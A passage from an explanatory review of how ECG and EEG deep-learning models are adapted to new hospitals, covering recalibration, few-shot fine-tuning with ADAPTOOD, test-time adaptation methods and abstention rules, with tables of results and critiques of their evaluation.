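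Simple recalibration has also worked for predicting future atrial fibrillation. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* describes a model that greatly overestimated the risk in a low-risk group until researchers adjusted it to that group's average risk. A hospital can adjust predictions for individual patients too. *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used patients' earlier ultrasound results and ECG scores to correct later predictions. Unlike Platt scaling, this correction can change how patients are ranked by risk, but it raised the internal AUROC only from 0.953 to 0.956.

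### Fine-tuning on a few labelled recordings

If the network ranks local patients poorly, its weights have to change. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing training on labelled recordings from the new site. With few recordings, training every layer risks overfitting, but training only the last layer may not adapt the network enough to the new signals.

Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, propose a method that lets the size of the shift decide how many layers to train. They first trained a convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation in 8,528 single-lead ECGs. For each new dataset, the method then works as follows:

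1. Reduce the signals to their main component and measure how far the new data lie from the old, using two statistical distances (Mahalanobis and Hellinger).
2. Divide each distance by 10 and average the two to get D, the severity of the shift.
3. Unfreeze L × [(1 − D) + e^(−αD)] / 2 of the network's L layers, starting from the output. The constant α sets how quickly the number falls.
4. Add low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original filters and trains a small correction to them.
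5. Try ten combinations of optimiser and learning rate, keep the best on validation data, and train for 20 epochs.

The table gives accuracy on five new datasets. "Best alternative" is the most accurate of four other methods: training from scratch, ordinary transfer learning and two kinds of domain adaptation.

| New data | Labelled samples | Best alternative | ADAPTOOD without step 5's search | ADAPTOOD |
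|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, healthy or not | 1,000 | 94.0% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| PTB, healthy or not | 1,000 | 87.5% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| MIMIC ECG, adult or newborn | 100 | 88.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC pulse signal, adult or newborn | 100 | 94.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| CODE-test, twelve leads, healthy or not | fewer than 827 | 89.4% | 90.6% | 92.2% |

ADAPTOOD was the most accurate method on every dataset. On PTB, its precision was 5.0 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The paper's summary gives a precision gain of up to 12.9% over the best alternatives, but that figure comes from a comparison with ordinary transfer learning on PTB.

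Much of ADAPTOOD's advantage came from its search for training settings. Averaged over the five datasets, its lead in accuracy was 3.6 points with the search and 1.3 points without it. The paper describes no such search for the alternatives, so they may have done worse partly because they were tuned less.

The experiment gives little support for measuring the severity of a shift. Vavaroutas and colleagues write that a larger shift should lead to more extensive fine-tuning, but their formula unfreezes fewer layers as D grows. The formula also divides D, a Hellinger distance, by 10. As usually defined, this distance cannot exceed 1, so D hardly affects the result. They also did not test a version that trained a fixed number of layers for comparison.

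The tests also differ from adaptation at a clinic. Heart rate alone might largely separate newborns from adults. The MIT-BIH segments come from only 48 recordings, and the paper doesn't say whether they were split by patient, so segments from the same patient may have appeared in both the training and test sets and inflated those scores. A hospital that fine-tunes a model needs to test it on local patients whose recordings were not used for tuning. The earlier external validation no longer applies, because it tested the model before it was fine-tuned.

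### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new site to change a network while it is in use. Many networks standardise each internal feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both learned from the training recordings. AdaBN, a common adaptation method, replaces both with values from the new recordings. This can remove a constant effect of the equipment but, like feature alignment, it can also remove real differences in disease.

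Another method, TENT, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right, but if they are wrong, the network assigns even higher probabilities to the wrong answers.

In *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, which is designed for ECGs. Their method keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the network, called the teacher. The teacher classifies the original ECG, and the main network learns to give the same answer for an altered version. This step happens only if the signal is clean enough and the teacher's probability for each diagnosis is below 0.3 or above 0.7. The method also keeps the network's internal features similar for the original and altered ECGs, both over the whole recording and beat by beat.

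They trained a residual network on PTB-XL to recognise six diagnoses and adapted it to the CPSC 2018 collection from China and the Georgia collection from the US. The table gives macro F1, averaged over the two collections, for three ways of receiving the new ECGs:

| Method | All at once | One by one, changes accumulate | One by one, reset after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
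| AdaBN | 49.5 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| TENT | 60.5 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 62.4 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

The general methods did not help on average and sometimes made performance much worse. The ECG method gained one to two points. The paper doesn't report the original network's score on PTB-XL, so it is unclear how much of the loss this gain recovered. It also doesn't describe how the team chose the method's thresholds. If they chose them using diagnoses from the Chinese and US collections, the gain would be biased upwards.

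Results for EEG are similar. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, across several models and tasks, adaptation improved performance inconsistently and often reduced it. Only one method, T3A, improved average balanced accuracy on familiar data, new data and recordings from in-ear electrodes. T3A adjusts only the final classifier, which may limit how much it can reduce performance.

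A network that keeps updating on new ECGs is also hard to validate, because a patient's result can depend on whose ECGs it processed earlier. Carter and colleagues had to lock their algorithm so that the same ECG would always produce the same result.

### Leaving uncertain recordings unclassified

A model can also abstain and pass a recording to a doctor. Carter and colleagues' software abstained when an ECG failed its input checks. Their figures imply that about 115 of the 2,040 patients it rejected (5.6%) had a low ejection fraction, compared with 7.9% of those it accepted. The checks therefore did not remove a disproportionate share of patients with the disease, unlike the quality filter in Mao and colleagues' test, which rejected a third of atrial fibrillation recordings.

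Abstaining on uncertain predictions is harder, because it requires identifying which predictions are likely to be wrong. One simple rule is to refer patients whose scores fall just below the cut-off. In the Russian study, referring everyone with a score between 0.0239 and 0.256 would have required examining 1,013 more people to find 12 more cases. The other seven missed cases had scores below 0.024, which a doctor would probably have taken as confident negatives.

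More elaborate uncertainty estimates can fail too. In Kutlu and Çolak's heart sound tests, the method that best identified doubtful cases within CirCor gave no higher uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar recordings. A rise in average uncertainty at a new site would not be enough to identify errors, because uncertainty could be equally high for right and wrong answers.

A hospital can check an abstention rule on labelled local recordings by comparing it with random refusal. Suppose a network classifies 80% of recordings correctly and refuses to classify a fifth of all recordings. Refusing at random would leave its accuracy on the rest at about 80%, whereas refusing exactly the recordings it gets wrong would raise it to 100%. The hospital should make the comparison separately for each diagnosis, because a rule can improve overall accuracy by refusing most recordings from patients with a rare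 disease.
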